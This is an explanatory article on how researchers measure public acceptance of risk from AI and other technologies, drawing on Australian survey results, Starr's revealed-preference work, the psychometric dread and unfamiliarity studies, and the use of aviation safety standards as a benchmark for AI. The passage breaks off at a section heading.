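# How much risk the public will accept from AI and other high-stakes technologies, and how long it will wait for safer ones

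## What it means to accept a risk, and how researchers ask about it

Acceptable risk is the level of danger that people are willing to tolerate for a given benefit. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have studied it since the 1970s. Nuclear power was an early case, and the same questions now arise for self-driving cars and artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the evidence comes from surveys and experiments that ask members of the public what dangers they would tolerate and what they would give up to reduce them. This is often money, but with AI it may be time, since one proposed way to make a powerful technology safer is to build it later.

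In 2025, researchers at the University of Queensland asked Australians a question of this kind in the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), which had 933 respondents. According to Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, 80% would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI if it cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%. Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills a very large number of people. Noetel, the psychologist who led the survey, does not give the question's wording or say how many deaths would count as a catastrophe.

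Suppose a respondent backs the delay. The researchers learn that, in the situation they described, she prefers AI later at a 0.5% risk to AI sooner at 5%. They can't conclude that she believes the real risk is 5%, because they supplied that figure. They also can't conclude that 0.5% is low enough for her. She might want to stop the technology at that level too, or she might have been willing to go ahead at 3% if that had been an option. She may not even be worried, since someone who expects little from AI may not mind waiting ten years.

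### Probability, severity and the unit of exposure

In ordinary speech a risk is, rather vaguely, something bad that might happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) sets out several more exact meanings, two of them numerical. Sometimes "risk" is simply the probability of an unwanted event, as when a doctor puts a smoker's risk of an early death at about 50%. In the standard technical sense, which an American study of reactor safety brought into risk analysis in 1975, it is probability multiplied by severity:

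risk = probability × severity

If severity is measured in deaths, multiplying it by probability gives the expected number of deaths. A 5% chance of an event that kills a million people comes to 50,000 expected deaths, and a 0.5% chance comes to 5,000. If the event kills all eight billion people alive, the figures are 400 million and 40 million. The SARA percentages are only probabilities. The word "catastrophic" indicates severity, but without a stated threshold, each respondent has to decide how severe that is. Waiting ten years to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5% would save 45,000 expected lives if "catastrophic" means a million deaths, and 360 million if it means that everyone dies.

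Few respondents are likely to do this multiplication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites linguistic evidence that the technical definitions of "risk" have barely affected how people use the word outside technical work. It also distinguishes decisions "under risk", where the probabilities are available, from decisions "under uncertainty", where they are missing or only partly known. A respondent who takes 5% and 0.5% as given is deciding under risk, but a government weighing a real delay would be deciding under uncertainty, because experts disagree about the first number and there may be no good estimate of the second.

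A probability also needs a unit of exposure, which is whatever the figure counts per: a flight, an hour, a person-year, a century. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, worked through an example with American road statistics from the 1960s and 1970s. They estimated that about one car trip per person in every 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident. The average American made about 800 trips a year, which puts the yearly chance at roughly 1 in 4,400. Over fifty years of driving, or 40,000 trips, the chance of at least one fatal accident is

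1 − (1 − 1/3,500,000)^40,000 ≈ 0.011

or about 1 in 90, assuming that every trip carries the same risk and that accidents strike independently. Americans as a whole made some 163 billion such trips a year, so the same rate means around 47,000 deaths annually. All these figures describe one danger. Slovic and colleagues thought that the choice among them explained part of the quarrel over seat belts: a motorist looks at the trip in front of him and sees nothing worth the bother, while a safety official looks at the whole country and sees thousands of avoidable deaths. Each, they argued, has some justice on his side.

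Comparisons between AI and other technologies run into this problem. Noetel compares a 1-in-30-million chance of death per commercial flight with forecasters' estimates of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, a period of roughly 75 years. He gives no period for the 5% risk in the delay question. Spread evenly, it would be about 1 in 1,500 a year over 75 years, or about 1 in 200 a year over ten years.

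### Likelihood, worry, acceptance and policy

Polls on technology often conflate four separate things: how likely a person thinks a harm is, how worried she is about it, how much of the risk she would accept, and what she wants the government to do.

Even questions about likelihood, which looks the simplest to measure, can be ambiguous. In October 2025 the polling company Roy Morgan asked Australians a yes-or-no question about whether they believed that AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades". Someone who puts the chance at one in a million can truthfully answer yes, while someone who puts it at 2% might answer no if she takes "a risk" to mean a serious one. Numerical scales avoid that ambiguity, but they can be too coarse to show small differences. *Appendix B*, a questionnaire from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, asks for the chance of various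 global risks within ten years and sorts the answers into seven bands. The lowest band runs from zero to 5%, so almost all of the cut that SARA described would fall within it and not show up in the results.

Worry depends on more than likelihood. A person may think job losses from AI very probable and lose no sleep over them because she is about to retire, or think a man-made plague improbable and dread it all the same. *Acceptance* brings in benefits as well. As Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, pointed out, people choose among courses of action that happen to carry risks, and do not take or refuse the risks in isolation. A simple model from psychology makes the difference visible:

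willingness to take a risk = perceived benefit − b × perceived risk

Here b is how heavily a person weighs danger against gain. Two people can agree on how dangerous a technology is and still disagree about using it, because one expects more gain from it or has a smaller b. So a person who rates a technology as very dangerous in a poll would not necessarily refuse it.

Some questionnaires do measure these things separately. In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026), participants first rated their concern about twelve named types of AI risk on a scale from 1 to 5. They then read descriptions of ten realistic AI applications that didn't name the risks involved, and rated how risky each one seemed and how willing they would be to adopt it. Willingness to adopt a product comes close to acceptance, but only of risks that a person can take on or decline individually, which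 isn't possible with the risk of a catastrophe.

Policy views are even less direct evidence of how much risk people will accept. A voter may want strict rules on AI because she distrusts the companies that build it, or because she would lose nothing under the rules, however likely she thinks harm is. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked experts and American voters to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 large-scale dangers from AI, and then to answer two questions about who should manage such risks and what should be done. It did not ask how much danger they would accept in return for what AI might bring, so readers have to guess at this when they try to connect the ratings to the policy views.

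### What people do and what they say

Economists distinguish two ways of finding out what people want. Researchers infer revealed preferences from what people do, such as which jobs they take at which wages or whether they pay extra for a safer car. They infer stated preferences from what people say they would choose in a described situation.

Behaviour reflects real choices whose consequences people bear, but it is harder to interpret than it looks. A driver who doesn't wear a seat belt seems to accept the added danger. Slovic and colleagues suggested instead that the chance of death on any single trip is too small to hold the driver's attention, and that each safe trip rewards skipping the effort. On that account, the driver never weighed the risk. The difficulty is more basic for AI catastrophe because there is no market where people can buy a lower chance of it. Research on the subject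 therefore relies heavily on stated preferences.

Both kinds of evidence are often expressed as sums of money. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to get something, such as a smaller chance of dying in a fire. Willingness to accept compensation is the least she would take to go without it, or to put up with a danger. Choosing between these measures means assuming who is entitled to what. Researchers who ask residents what they would pay a chemical plant to cut its emissions treat pollution as the starting point, while those who ask what the plant would have to pay the residents treat clean air as the starting point. The answers can differ, if only because income limits what a person can pay but not what she can demand.

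Willingness to wait is the length of delay a person would support in exchange for a stated cut in a technology's risk. It is like willingness to pay, but measured in years instead of money. A person who pays for safety spends her own money, but a person who votes for a delay also makes everyone else who would have used the technology wait.

### The main ways of asking

The format of a question matters more in polls about accepting risk from technology than in polls on familiar subjects. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues warned in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980) that people may have no well-formed preferences about new and complicated hazards, so their answers can depend on subtle features of the question. The sample questions below are illustrations and do not come from any survey.

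| Format | Sample question | What the answer gives |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | "How likely is an AI catastrophe in the next ten years, from 0% to 100%?" | A belief or a feeling, on a scale |
| Agree/disagree item | "The government should slow down AI. Do you agree or disagree?" | A position on one statement |
| Forced choice | "Which worries you more, too much regulation of AI or too little?" | A ranking of the options on offer |
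| Threshold question | "Would you accept a 1% chance of catastrophe for a cure for cancer? And 2%? And 5%?" | The point at which a person refuses |
| Contingent valuation | "Would you pay $200 a year in extra tax to halve the chance of an AI catastrophe?" | A value in money |
| Choice experiment | "Plan A: AI in two years, 5% risk. Plan B: AI in twelve years, 0.5% risk. Which do you prefer?" | A rate of exchange between features |

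Direct ratings are quick, and researchers can repeat them across many hazards. But they involve no trade-off, so a respondent can call everything severe. The scores are also easy to misuse. *Appendix B* codes a "minor" impact as 1 and a "catastrophic" one as 4, so multiplying those codes by the likelihoods would treat a catastrophe as only four times as bad as a minor setback. An agree/disagree item also involves no trade-off, so a respondent can favour slower AI without hearing what she would lose by it.

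A forced-choice question makes respondents rank the options listed, but it leaves no room for other answers. Noetel describes a SARA item that asked whether people worried more that the government would regulate AI too little or too much. Someone who expected it to get the balance about right still had to pick one. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* asked participants whether AI risks should be managed by technology companies, by national governments, or by a single option covering international treaties, organisations and NGOs. They had to choose one, so a person who wanted all of them involved could not say so.

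In a threshold question, the researcher fixes the benefit and the harm, then raises the probability of harm until the person refuses. The researcher takes the last probability the person accepted as their maximum acceptable risk, which is the highest probability of a stated harm that they would accept for a stated benefit. The estimate is only as precise as the steps between probabilities, so someone who accepts 2% and refuses 5% could have a limit anywhere between the two. The ten-year question in SARA resembles one step of a threshold question that varies the length of the delay. The survey also asked about a delay of 50 years.

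Contingent valuation estimates how much people would pay for something that is not sold. The researcher describes a programme, what it would achieve and how people would pay for it, then either asks for the most they would pay or names a price and asks whether they would pay it. In the yes-or-no version, each respondent sees a randomly chosen price. The share who agree normally falls as the price rises, and the price at which half agree is an estimate of the median willingness to pay.

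A choice experiment, also called a conjoint study, varies several features at once. Each respondent sees pairs of options whose features (the chance of catastrophe, the length of the delay, the benefits) the researcher has set at random, and picks one from each pair. Over many choices the researcher can estimate how much each feature adds to or takes from an option's appeal. In the simplest version,

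appeal = benefits − a × (risk in percentage points) − c × (years of delay)

and a divided by c is the number of years that people would wait to remove one percentage point of risk. If that rate were two years per point, a cut from 5% to 0.5% would be worth nine years, and a person with that rate would turn down a ten-year delay. To support it she needs a rate of at least 2.2 years per point. On this model, that lower bound is all that a yes to the SARA question establishes about her, whereas a choice experiment could estimate the average rate itself. The model does assume that going from 5% to 4% is worth as much to people as going from 1% to zero, which a researcher can test by including enough different levels of risk.

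## What makes a risk acceptable

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate how much danger the public accepts. He relied on revealed preference, inferring people's tolerance from records of how many of them died instead of asking them.

1. By trial, error and correction, society arrives at an acceptable balance between what a technology gives and what it costs in lives.
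2. National accident records are good enough to show where that balance lies.
3. The balance lasts long enough to be useful for prediction.
4. So the risks people already live with, set against the benefits they get, show how much risk they will accept from a new technology.

Otway and Cohen (1975) point out in *Revealed Preferences* that Starr labelled the claims about accident records and prediction as assumptions. But his argument depends most on the claim about trial and error, because without it a death rate shows only how many people died.

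Starr compared miners' accident rates with their wages, and the death rates from several activities with the dollar value he assigned to each. He reported that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He also drew separate curves for voluntary and involuntary activities, and concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. It seemed to him that people judge other risks against the risk of death from disease. He found that the risk from war to society as a whole was not very different from the average risk from disease.

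Starr examined private flying, commercial flying and driving separately. He put commercial aviation on the involuntary curve, which is debatable, since most passengers choose to fly. If the thousandfold rule holds, people who fly their own planes for pleasure should tolerate far more danger than airline passengers do. Starr also showed that more people used airlines and cars as each became safer. The risk of dying while driving had settled slightly below the risk of death from disease, and because so many people drove, he thought this level "probably represents a true societal judgment".

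### Problems with the accident statistics

Otway and Cohen went back to Starr's data and fitted a separate curve to each set of points. The cube law did not survive.

| Data | Accepted risk rises with | Effect of doubling the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Starr's general rule | benefit cubed | 8 times the risk |
| Miners' extra pay for danger | benefit, roughly in proportion | 2 times the risk |
| Voluntary activities | benefit to the power 1.8 | 3.5 times the risk |
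| Involuntary activities | benefit to the sixth power | 64 times the risk |

For the miners, the difference came from what was counted as the benefit. Starr had used the whole wage, but a miner would be paid something even for safe work. Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour, about what workers in basic services earned in 1967, and treated the rest as pay for danger. They also noticed that large coal mines generally paid better than small ones even though small mines had more accidents, so danger can't have been the only thing that determined wages.

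The curve for involuntary risks had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position was arbitrary, and a curve through the other three depends heavily on each of them. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much national income would disappear without it. Otway and Cohen showed that a method based on the utilities' output gives at most about $100. They used this figure to show that a reasonable change of method could move a point by a factor of ten, and did not claim that it was the right one.

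The thousandfold ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk also can't be constant if voluntary risk rises with the 1.8th power of benefit and involuntary risk with the sixth. If the ratio is 1,000 at some level of benefit, it is about 54 at twice that benefit, and the curves cross at a higher level still. Otway and Cohen accepted that choice and personal control matter to people, but called any particular number speculative. They acknowledged that Starr had hedged his results, and complained mainly that other writers had come to treat them as "quasi-laws" of human behaviour.

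Even better data on accident rates would not have shown which risks people accept, because people can endure a risk without consenting to it. Counting a miner in a town with one employer as having accepted the danger of the pit is a mistake, since his choice shows only that he preferred the job to being out of work. He may also not have known the danger. As Otway and Cohen observed, people respond to risks as they perceive them, while accident records cover only the actual risks. People also take risks for prestige and other social reasons that the records leave out.

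A defender of Starr could answer that, over decades, people who dislike a danger organise, sue and vote until it falls to a level they accept. This is plausible for some dangers, but it assumes that the people exposed have the power to force a correction and that society can learn from its mistakes. An event that kills most of the population would leave few people to correct the mistake, so trial and error cannot establish how large a chance of such an event is acceptable.

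### Asking people to set the level themselves

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, surgery, skiing and food colouring. Some rated how much each item benefits society, and others rated the risk of dying from it. They gave the least beneficial or least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item twice as risky got 20.

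All the respondents then said whether the present risk of each item was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be. The instructions defined an acceptable risk as one that is "good enough", meaning that further safety would not be worth what it cost. Anyone who called a risk too high stated how many times safer the activity would have to become, and anyone who thought it could be riskier stated by how much. The researchers turned these answers into an adjustment factor, above 1 for activities that should be safer and below 1 for those that could be riskier, and calculated

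acceptable risk = perceived risk ÷ adjustment factor

If respondents score an activity's risk at 50 and want it five times safer, its acceptable risk is 10.

Respondents judged half of the risks too high, 40% acceptable and 10% lower than necessary. This counts against Starr's assumption that present levels of risk are acceptable. The results gave more support to his idea that people tolerate more risk for more benefit. Perceived benefit had little to do with how risky an activity seemed, but it did correlate with the acceptable level of risk, at 0.42 among those who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits. Squaring these correlations shows that benefit accounts for about 10% to 18% of the variation in acceptable risk, which is a weak relationship and far from a cube law.

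### Dread and unfamiliarity

To find out what else mattered, Fischhoff and colleagues asked respondents to rate every item on nine qualities, using a scale from 1 to 7. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with a new sample in 2013. These are some of the average ratings from the 2013 sample.

| Quality (1 to 7) | Nuclear power | Commercial aviation | Motor vehicles | Skiing |
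|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 5.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Immediate to delayed | 4.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Known to unknown, for those exposed | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Known to unknown, for science | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | 2.2 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| New to old | 3.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| Kills one at a time to many at once | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
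| Common to dreaded | 5.3 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Certain not to be fatal to certain to be fatal | 5.7 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.8 |

The nine qualities overlap considerably. For example, when people see an activity as new, they also tend to think its dangers are poorly understood. Fischhoff and colleagues therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions in many correlated ratings, and found two factors. The first, now called unfamiliarity or "unknown risk", accounted for 59% of the variation. Risks that scored high on it were new, involuntary, delayed, hard to control and poorly understood. The second, "dread risk", accounted for another 21% and mainly reflected how likely an accident was to be fatal, along with how many people it could kill at once and how much gut-level fear it aroused. The labels are only approximate, since in 1978 the rating for dread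 was tied about equally to both factors.

In the 1978 ratings, involuntary risks were also the newer, less controllable and less well-understood ones. So even if society does tolerate more deaths from voluntary activities, as Starr argued, we can't tell from accident records whether people care about having a choice, being in control, or knowing what they are facing. Voluntariness on its own had almost no correlation with perceived risk in the ratings (0.08).

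### What changed by 2013

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 people in the United States online and removed eight who failed attention checks. The remaining 75 were more varied than the League members, whom the original researchers had described as generally liberal and environmentally minded. The two samples ranked the activities similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. Two factors again explained most of the variation, but their shares were closer, at 47% for unfamiliarity and 37% for dread. Involuntariness and lack of control, which had been associated with unfamiliarity in 1978, were now associated at least as closely with dread. Nuclear power remained one of the most dreaded items but fell to tenth place on unfamiliarity, where it had once stood out.

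People also called fewer of the risks too high (26%, down from 50%) and more of them acceptable (66%, up from 40%). Fox-Glassman and Weber think this is probably because many of the activities had become safer, citing falls in smoking and in the rate of gun deaths. But the change in sample could also explain it, and they acknowledge that neither study was large enough for a proper statistical comparison.

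The results on acceptance did not replicate. In 1978, the riskier an activity seemed, the more people wanted its risk reduced, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. In 2013, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too small to distinguish from chance. The link between benefit and acceptable risk also disappeared. Dread and unfamiliarity together explained 60% of the variation in how risky activities seemed but only 21% of the variation in how much risk people would accept, and adding benefit did not improve the prediction.

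Some individual answers suggest a reason for caution about both the old pattern and its disappearance. Respondents who had rated risks gave handguns the highest score, 77, but wanted almost no reduction. The same people wanted skiing to be 12 times safer. Taken literally, their answers mean they would accept 28 times as much risk from handguns as from skiing. It is hard to believe they meant this. The instructions may partly explain these answers. They described an unacceptable risk as one that calls for "serious action, such as legislation", so the question also picked up views on policy. An American who opposes gun control could well call the risk from handguns acceptable on those terms, however many deaths she thinks guns cause.

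The answers on flying are more believable, and they contradict Starr's rule. People gave private and commercial aviation similar scores for risk (37 and 34) and for voluntariness (2.5 and 2.9), but they wanted private flying to be more than twice as safe and thought airlines could be somewhat riskier than they were. Respondents also did not consistently want larger safety improvements for the technologies they dreaded more. They wanted nuclear power to be about two and a half times safer, and cars between about five and eight times safer.

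### Do people judge risk and benefit separately?

Across the 30 activities, perceived risk and perceived benefit were unrelated in both studies. Much other research on technology finds that the more useful people consider something, the safer they tend to consider it. That pattern is odd if the ratings are accurate. Society has little reason to keep technologies that are dangerous and useless, so one might expect the dangerous ones still in use to be more beneficial than the safe ones.

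The usual explanation is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of something by their general feeling about it. Someone who dislikes nuclear power rates its risks as high and its benefits as low without having examined either. An inverse correlation does not prove this, because the same fact can be a reason for both ratings. A driverless car that misreads the road is both less useful and more dangerous, so a person who has heard that such cars do this could reasonably rate them worse on both. Researchers can separate the two explanations by telling people only about a technology's benefits and checking whether their estimate of its danger falls.

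If feelings do drive both judgments, the model of risk-taking as perceived benefit minus a weighted perceived risk becomes harder to use, because it treats benefit and risk as separate inputs. A respondent who hears that a technology may cure cancer could raise her estimate of the benefit and also lower her estimate of the danger. She would then seem more willing to accept risk than she is.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) found the inverse link between perceived risk and benefit for AI. In the study, 1,100 people in Germany and 119 academic AI experts each rated 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do or be in ten years, such as "carries out medical diagnoses" or "destroys humanity". They rated how likely each development was, how much risk it posed to them personally, how useful it was, and whether it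 would be positive or negative overall. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. The correlation was weaker among the experts, at −0.30.

Averaging can make such patterns look stronger than they are in any one person's mind. The studies of 30 activities first averaged everyone's ratings of each activity and then looked for relationships among the averages. Suppose that each rating consists of a view everyone shares plus a personal quirk, that the quirks vary twice as much as the shared views, and that they are independent of one another. If the shared views of two qualities correlate at 0.9, then across the activities a single person's ratings correlate at

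0.9 ÷ (1 + 2) = 0.3

while the averages of 33 people correlate at

0.9 ÷ (1 + 2/33) ≈ 0.85

Averaging across people cancels out their individual quirks, and the pattern that remains looks like a law of psychology. Fox-Glassman and Weber concede that their averages probably overstate how consistent individuals are.

Brauner and colleagues analysed their data in two ways, and the results show the effect of averaging. When they compared people, perceived risk and benefit explained 55% of the variation in overall verdicts on AI among experts and 82% among the public. When they averaged across people and compared the 71 topics, these figures rose to 92% and 96%. The inverse link between risk and benefit, however, grew from −0.30 to −0.53 among experts but weakened from −0.64 to −0.52 among the public. Even the comparison between people relies on averages, since each person's score combines 15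 topics.

### Where AI fits

The public rated AI as riskier than the experts did (35 against 19 on a scale from −100 to +100) and as less useful (−5 against 15). The two groups also appear to weigh risk differently. In the comparison between people, perceived risk counted for about half as much as perceived benefit in the public's overall judgment of AI, and about a third as much in the experts'. The public might therefore judge AI more harshly even if both groups agreed on the facts. But this difference in weighting is much smaller in the comparison between topics, and judging AI positively or negatively overall is not the same as accepting a risk. The expert sample was also small and mostly German, and the researchers recruited it partly through their own contacts.

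Brauner and colleagues did not ask about dread, newness or voluntariness, so their data can't place AI on the two factors directly. Like a nuclear accident, an AI catastrophe could kill many people at once, and nobody could avoid it through personal skill or by declining to take part. But AI also has many ordinary uses, and the public's risk ratings differ widely among them. People saw little personal risk in AI as a helper with their tasks (2) or as a conversation partner in elderly care (−6). They saw much more in AI that decides on hiring and firing (58), administers justice (65) or supervises private life (67). This looks like the old preference for risks that people choose and control, although the statements differ in many other ways. The public rated the risk of self-flying planes at 37, while the experts rated it at −13.

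The public gave the statement that AI "destroys humanity" a risk score of 42. More than twenty other statements scored higher, including one about AI writing the news. Hardly anyone can think automated journalism would be worse for them than extinction, so people probably lowered the score because they doubted extinction would happen. They rated the destruction of humanity as unlikely (−20) and news written by AI as likely (56). A single rating of "risk" mixes how bad an outcome would be with how probable it is, and it doesn't show how small the probability would have to be for people to accept the risk.

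## Commercial aviation as a yardstick for AI

One way to decide how small a risk has to be is to match the risk of a technology people already use, as SARA did with commercial aviation. Noetel reports that 94% of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as flying, and he argues that AI is at least 4,000 times more dangerous than flying. Both claims depend on what "as safe as flying" means.

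### How dangerous flying is

Arnold Barnett, a professor of management science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), measures air safety in deaths per boarding, the number of passengers killed divided by the number of passenger boardings. Other analysts use deaths per passenger mile or fatal accidents per flight hour. Barnett prefers deaths per boarding because it measures a traveller's chance of dying on a given flight. He and Jan Reig Torra, a former MIT graduate student, found one death per 13.7 million boardings worldwide between 2018 and 2022, MIT News reported in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. At that rate, a person who flew once a day would go about 37,500 years on average before being killed on a flight. The count includes deaths from accidents and deliberate attacks, but not from Covid-19 caught on planes.

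The risk varies widely between countries. In the two groups of countries with the best records, one of which includes Australia, it was about 1 in 80 million. In the remaining countries it was 36.5 times as high, or about 1 in 2.2 million. The 1 in 80 million figure depends heavily on a single Chinese crash in 2022, which accounted for 123 of the 153 deaths. Without that crash, the risk would have been about 1 in 400 million.

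The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), publishes a different statistic called fatality risk. A crash that kills everyone on board counts as one full loss, a crash that kills half of them counts as half a loss, and IATA divides the total by the number of flights. A small propeller plane crash therefore counts as much as a jumbo jet crash that kills the same share of the people on board. The risk averaged 0.12 full losses per million flights between 2021 and 2025, and 0.03 per million for airlines that belong to IATA.

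| Measure | Years | Chance of death |
|---|---|---|
| Per boarding, worldwide | 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |
| Per boarding, countries with the best records | 2018–2022 | 1 in 80 million |
| Per boarding, countries with the worst records | 2018–2022 | 1 in 2.2 million |
| Per flight, all airlines | 2021–2025 | 1 in 8.3 million |
| Per flight, IATA members | 2021–2025 | 1 in 33 million |
| Per flight, Noetel's figure | not stated | 1 in 30 million |

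Noetel also puts deaths in commercial aviation at about 150 a year. He may have reached his figure of 1 in 30 million by dividing 4.5 billion passengers by 150 deaths. Airlines carried nearly 5 billion people in 2025, according to the United Nations aviation agency's *International Civil Aviation Organization analysis reveals major priorities for air transport safety* (2026). IATA counted 394 deaths on board that year, and an average of 198 a year since 2021. With 5 billion passengers, those figures come to about 1 in 13 million and 1 in 25 million. Noetel's number is reasonable, but it describes a better-than-average year.

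The aviation standard also becomes stricter as flying gets safer. Between 1968 and 1977 there was one death per 350,000 boardings, and Barnett finds that the risk has halved roughly every ten years since. If this continues, an AI system that is only as safe as flying is today will be about twice as risky as flying in the mid-2030s.

### The one-in-a-billion rule

Engineers design new planes to meet a safety target, which is different from the accident rate of planes already flying. Under American aviation rules from 1988, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites, any failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

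Regulators got to this number from the accident record of earlier airliners, which had about one serious accident in every million flight hours. Faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. New designs ought to do no worse, so regulators set the limit for all such faults together at one serious accident per ten million hours. But nobody can check a combined limit until every system on the plane has been analysed. They therefore assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible faults that could bring it down, and gave each one an equal share of the total:

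(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 10) ÷ 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The figure of a hundred faults was an arbitrary round number. The rule applies separately to each fault that could bring down an airliner, so it doesn't limit the overall crash rate. If an airliner had a hundred such faults and each only just met the rule, they would together cause a crash once in ten million flight hours on average. Pilot error, bad weather and sabotage would add to that rate.

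No manufacturer can confirm through test flights that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, which is almost forty years of the world's airline traffic if the average flight lasts two hours. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and use those rates to calculate the risk for the whole system. If a part fails once in 100,000 hours and the plane carries two of them, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, as long as no single event can disable both.

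### Whether the public chose this level

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a way of certifying AI systems, attributes the one-in-a-billion rule to expert consensus. Nobody asked passengers how safe planes should be. They have boarded planes at every level of risk on offer since the 1960s, including one 39 times as high as today's. Starr would have said the public chose the level indirectly, by flying, but flying shows only that passengers tolerated each level, not how much risk would have made them stop. Fox-Glassman and Weber's respondents even thought it would be acceptable for airlines to be somewhat riskier.

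Some evidence suggests that people want more protection in the air than on the ground. In a 2004 Swedish study, Carlsson and colleagues found that people would pay more to remove the same small risk of death from a flight than from a taxi ride. Fear of flying is one likely reason. Respondents who name aviation as the standard for AI may therefore be choosing the technology where danger feels greatest to them, without having a particular level of safety in mind.

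Crashes change what people say about flying. In January 2025, a collision over Washington, D.C. killed 67 people. The Points Guy's *Fear of flying* (2026) reports two American polls that the travel website commissioned, one in the weeks or months after the crash and one about a year later. In 2025, 27% of respondents called air travel very safe and 28% said it wasn't safe. In 2026, 37% called it very safe and 11% said it wasn't. Confidence seems to have recovered, but Harris ran the first poll and YouGov the second, so differences in their methods may explain some of the change.

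In the 2026 poll, 46% said recent accidents had made them more nervous. Among flyers with any fear of flying, 38% said the fear had changed their plans. About 9% had delayed a trip, 9% had cancelled one, and 20% had travelled some other way. Yet airlines carried more people in 2025 than ever before, so the polls give little reason to think passengers found the risk unacceptable.

Avoiding air travel can lead to more deaths. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 2001, and that the extra road deaths outnumbered the passengers who had died on the four hijacked planes. Critics have questioned how much of the rise in road deaths came from extra driving, since people may also have driven worse under stress. If Gigerenzer is right, people took a larger risk because it frightened them less than flying.

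These reactions follow individual disasters more closely than accident rates. Few passengers know whether their chance of dying is 1 in 8 million or 1 in 80 million. IATA counted fewer accidents in 2025 than in 2024 (51 against 54) but 150 more deaths, and two crashes accounted for 77% of onboard deaths in 2025.

Passengers have opinions about features they can see. AIPA, a pilots' association with an interest in the answer, reports in *Passengers reject single-pilot flights* that 89% of Australians would feel less safe with one pilot at the controls instead of two. Europe's aviation regulator planned a public survey for 2026 on five possible uses of AI in aviation, including planes that taxi by themselves. As Money.ro reported in *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?*, the regulator has said the answers won't decide whether it certifies a system.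 A technology the public likes must still pass every technical test. On this evidence, experts set the level of safety in aviation and the public came to rely on it.

### What 94% of Australians agreed to

SARA's aviation result comes from the same 933 Australians who answered its questions about delay. Noetel's article doesn't describe how the researchers recruited them. An earlier round, in January and February 2024, had a nationally representative sample of 1,141, according to *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*, which the researchers wrote for The Conversation. Neither Noetel's article nor the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) quotes the aviation question, but the latter cites a technical report of 26 November 2025 as the source of the figures.

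The wording matters more than usual because the researchers have taken a public position on the subject. Michael Noetel writes in his Future of Life Institute profile that he led and funded SARA, and that he thinks AI is the most likely existential risk of the coming century. He also chairs Effective Altruism Australia, part of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has made AI catastrophe one of its main concerns. His University of Queensland page lists comparing AI with the safety standards of other industries as part of his current work. After the 2024 round, he and his colleagues used the results to call for stronger government action.

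The comparison with aviation was already part of the Australian debate. Shortly before the 2025 federal election, the campaign group Australians for AI Safety argued that strict safety regulation had allowed aviation to flourish and would do the same for AI, Information Age reported. The 94% figure could still be right, because researchers with strong views can run good surveys. But readers need the exact question to judge whether it was leading.

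Even a neutral question would be ambiguous. "Expect" can mean "predict" or "demand", though respondents probably meant "demand", since only 23% of them trusted technology companies to keep AI safe. "AI" could mean the chatbots they already use or a much more powerful system that does not exist yet. "The safety standards of commercial aviation" could mean a death rate or a system of inspections, licences and accident investigations. Someone who wants AI companies to be inspected as airlines are is not necessarily asking for a risk of 1 in 30 million.

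The question, as Noetel describes it, also didn't ask respondents to give anything up for safety. When SARA did include a benefit in exchange for the risk, only half refused a 1% chance of catastrophe, which is far above any aviation standard. The 94% is good evidence that Australians want AI to be very safe, but weak evidence for any particular limit on risk.

### Where "4,000 times" comes from

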